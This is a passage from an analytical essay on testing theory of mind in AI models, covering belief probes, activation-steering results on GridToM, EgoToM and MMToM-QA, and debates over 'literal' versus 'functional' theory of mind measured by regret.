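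A model could still pass by working out lines of sight, which is roughly Andrews's objection. Adding a question about what the partner expects would make the test harder. If he has never been behind the see-through screen, he will assume it is opaque and expect the woman to look in the bag, although she saw everything. To answer correctly for both of them, the model has to apply the demonstration to her but not to him. None of the benchmarks for video models discussed so far includes such a test.

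### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

With machines, unlike infants, researchers can also look inside. Most language and video-language models process their input in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, units that gather information from different parts of the input. A head's output is a list of numbers $\mathbf x$, called its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from those numbers:

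$$P(\text{true}\mid\mathbf x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b)}}$$

The weights $\mathbf w$ define a direction. The further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the probe's confidence that the answer is "true".

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a text-only language model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They followed each version with a statement about the milk and trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

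| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True? | True according to Noor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| Yes | oat milk | no | no |
| No | almond milk | yes | no |
| No | oat milk | no | yes |

Many heads carried the answer to the factual question. Most probes for Noor's view did no better than guessing, but some in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. If a head stored two separate facts, whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, a probe could be at most 75% accurate. This is because these probes can only draw a straight boundary, and no straight boundary gets more than three of the table's four rows right. So the best heads seem to have combined the two facts already.

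But they may have combined them by a simple rule about the words "does not see". Picking the best of about a thousand heads somewhat inflates the top scores. A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe finds. For example, when Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction the probe had learned for Noor's belief, the model's answers hardly changed.

### Pushing the answer

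Such a push is called an intervention. Researchers choose the heads with the most accurate probes, then add a multiple of the chosen direction to each head's output while the model is answering. For a head with output $\mathbf x$, the new output is

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x+\alpha\sigma\boldsymbol\theta$$

where $\boldsymbol\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model's own weights stay the same.

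Zhu and colleagues had more success with a direction for "true according to Noor but actually false". Li and colleagues applied the method to two video-language models on GridToM, training their probes on the part of the dataset not set aside for testing. For true-belief scenes, they contrasted a right statement with a wrong one. For false-belief scenes, they contrasted the view of the whole grid with the yellow triangle's view, in which everything beyond the closed door was blacked out.

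The table gives scores before and after the interventions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, stories | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% | 3% → 7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, stories | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% | 17% → 1% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B, GridToM text and video | 53.2% → 63.8% | 42.8% → 51.6% | 0.8% → 22.0% | 4.8% → 6.6% |
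| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B, GridToM video | 50.8% → 54.4% | 48.2% → 51.2% | 0.4% → 16.4% | 1.4% → 10.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, GridToM text and video | 26.6% → 60.4% | 97.0% → 97.4% | 23.6% → 31.2% | 0% → impossible |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, GridToM video | 52.2% → 53.8% | 48.6% → 52.2% | 5.2% → 18.6% | 4.4% → 12.6% |

Mistral had the best result. Its accuracy on true beliefs fell somewhat, but it got nearly twice as many pairs right, and random directions had almost no effect. The direction also helped somewhat when Zhu and colleagues reused it on questions about what a character would do next. DeepSeek's result is less impressive because it got hardly any more pairs right. Its false-belief score rose by 27 points because it answered much more often that characters were mistaken.

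On GridToM, before the intervention, LLaVA gave the same answer to both scenes in nearly every pair. With only the video, the intervention made it give different answers to the two scenes in 136 of 500 pairs. Both answers were right in 82 of these pairs and wrong in 54. That is better than chance, but much of the increase in pairs with both answers right comes from the model giving different answers more often. With text as well, about three-quarters of the changes were in the right direction. Even then, LLaVA got both answers right in fewer pairs than random guessing would.

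Qwen's published scores with text and video can't all be correct. If it answered correctly on 60.4% of the true-belief scenes and 97.4% of the false-belief scenes, it must have got both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the published figure is 31.2%.

A probe that contrasts a partly blacked-out video with a complete one could succeed by detecting the black squares. But Li and colleagues report that the direction for the triangle's view helped more than the one for the whole grid, so it presumably captures something relevant. The evidence would be more convincing if the contrasting videos looked equally complete.

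### VisionToM and the direction of right answers

VisionToM, which Liu and colleagues published in March 2026, adds two directions to 64 heads at once. To get the visual direction, they slightly altered the frames of each EgoToM video, in 300 small steps chosen to make the model get the question wrong, and subtracted the activations for the altered video from those for the original. To get what they call the reasoning direction, they kept the video the same and compared the activations for the right answer with those for the wrong ones. Small networks learned to turn the activations for each type of wrong answer into those for the right answer.

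They worked out both on 30% of the questions and tested on the rest. These are the results for belief.

| Model | Unchanged | Visual only | Reasoning only | Both | Random | Both, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video 7B | 38.9% | 39.2% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 39.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.6% | 35.6% | 40.6% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 43.6% | 45.3% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 43.6% | 35.5% |

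Random directions had almost no effect and reversed ones made performance worse, so the method clearly found directions that affect the answers. On about 234 test questions, each small model gained about 15 correct answers and the large one gained about 38. Making the small models attend more to the video didn't improve their performance on belief questions. Nearly all of their improvement came from the reasoning direction.

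That direction separates right answers from wrong ones and doesn't distinguish one person's belief from another's. Because of how EgoToM's answers were produced and filtered, a direction learned from about 100 belief questions could just steer a model towards the style of the right answers, or away from the answers that sound most natural. But the small models' free-form answers about belief also improved, with the share both correct and informative rising from 19.2% to 30.8% for LLaVA and from 23.7% to 27.9% for Qwen. This favours VisionToM, since picking up the style of the listed options wouldn't obviously improve free-form answers.

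Liu and colleagues also applied the directions learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA without retraining. The small Qwen model's score on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3%, which they see as a sign that the directions capture transferable reasoning rather than dataset-specific shortcuts. But that is still below the 67% a model would get by giving the same answer to every belief question. With directions learned on MMToM-QA itself, the model scored 70.7%, only slightly above that baseline.

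To help explain the gains on EgoToM, researchers could run a control that learns the reasoning direction from the questions and answers without the videos, then measure how much of the improvement remains. To test for belief specifically, they could take the activations from a scene where the woman watched the apple being moved and insert them into a matched scene where she missed it. If those activations represent her belief, the model should now say that she will look in the drawer, while its answers about where the apple is and what her partner thinks should stay the same. If all three answers change, the intervention has altered more than her belief.

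### Does it matter how a system gets the answer?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement about machines comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Some researchers ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches them by the same computation. Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication, where a program that adds every problem it fails to a lookup table will keep improving without ever learning to multiply. They want tests of the computation, in which a model trains on one kind of situation and is tested on another that depends on the same principle. For video, that might mean training on scenes where a closed door blocks someone's view and testing on scenes where the person's back is turned.

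Hu and colleagues also warn that a harder test is not always a better one. Some language models predict that a person looking at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will think it contains chocolate. This error could reflect a failure to understand transparency rather than belief, and people also do worse on these altered stories. The researchers therefore recommend controlling for the other abilities a test requires, and measuring human scores instead of assuming that people would get everything right.

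Matching the human computation is difficult mainly because nobody knows what it is. Hu and colleagues mention three candidates: reversing a theory of how minds cause actions, simulating the other person with one's own decision-making, and inferring mental states directly from visible features. If people sometimes do the last, a behaviour-reading machine might match them quite well. A robot could also do its job by a method that no human uses. Hu and colleagues' case for testing generalisation still holds, because a robot will meet situations that no benchmark contains, whatever method it uses.

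Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, care about what a system does with its predictions. They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind, and they measure the second by regret, the reward a player loses by not making the best responses:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t^{*}-r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the player got in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward the best strategy would have got. Language models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Llama 2 70B Chat predicted that move 92% of the time, yet its regret was 0.86 per round, not much better than the 1.0 expected from random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.12. A later reasoning model, a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly, with a regret of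 0.07, but predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time.

Those are old models, but later papers have adopted the distinction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the knowing-doing gap, and *EnactToM* (2026) tests functional theory of mind in embodied agents. Most question-answering benchmarks for video can fairly be criticized on the same grounds, because they never require a model to act on its answer.

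However, the game has an obvious weakness as a test of theory of mind. A small program that learned from the previous round's moves had a regret of 0.08, far lower than any of the language models in the first experiment, and nobody would say that it understood its opponent's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they use "theory of mind" to describe a capability, regardless of how a system achieves it. But functional tests are then as open to the behaviour-reading objection as the tests they would replace. A better test would use an opponent whose next move depended on something she had failed to see, because her past moves would not be enough to predict it.
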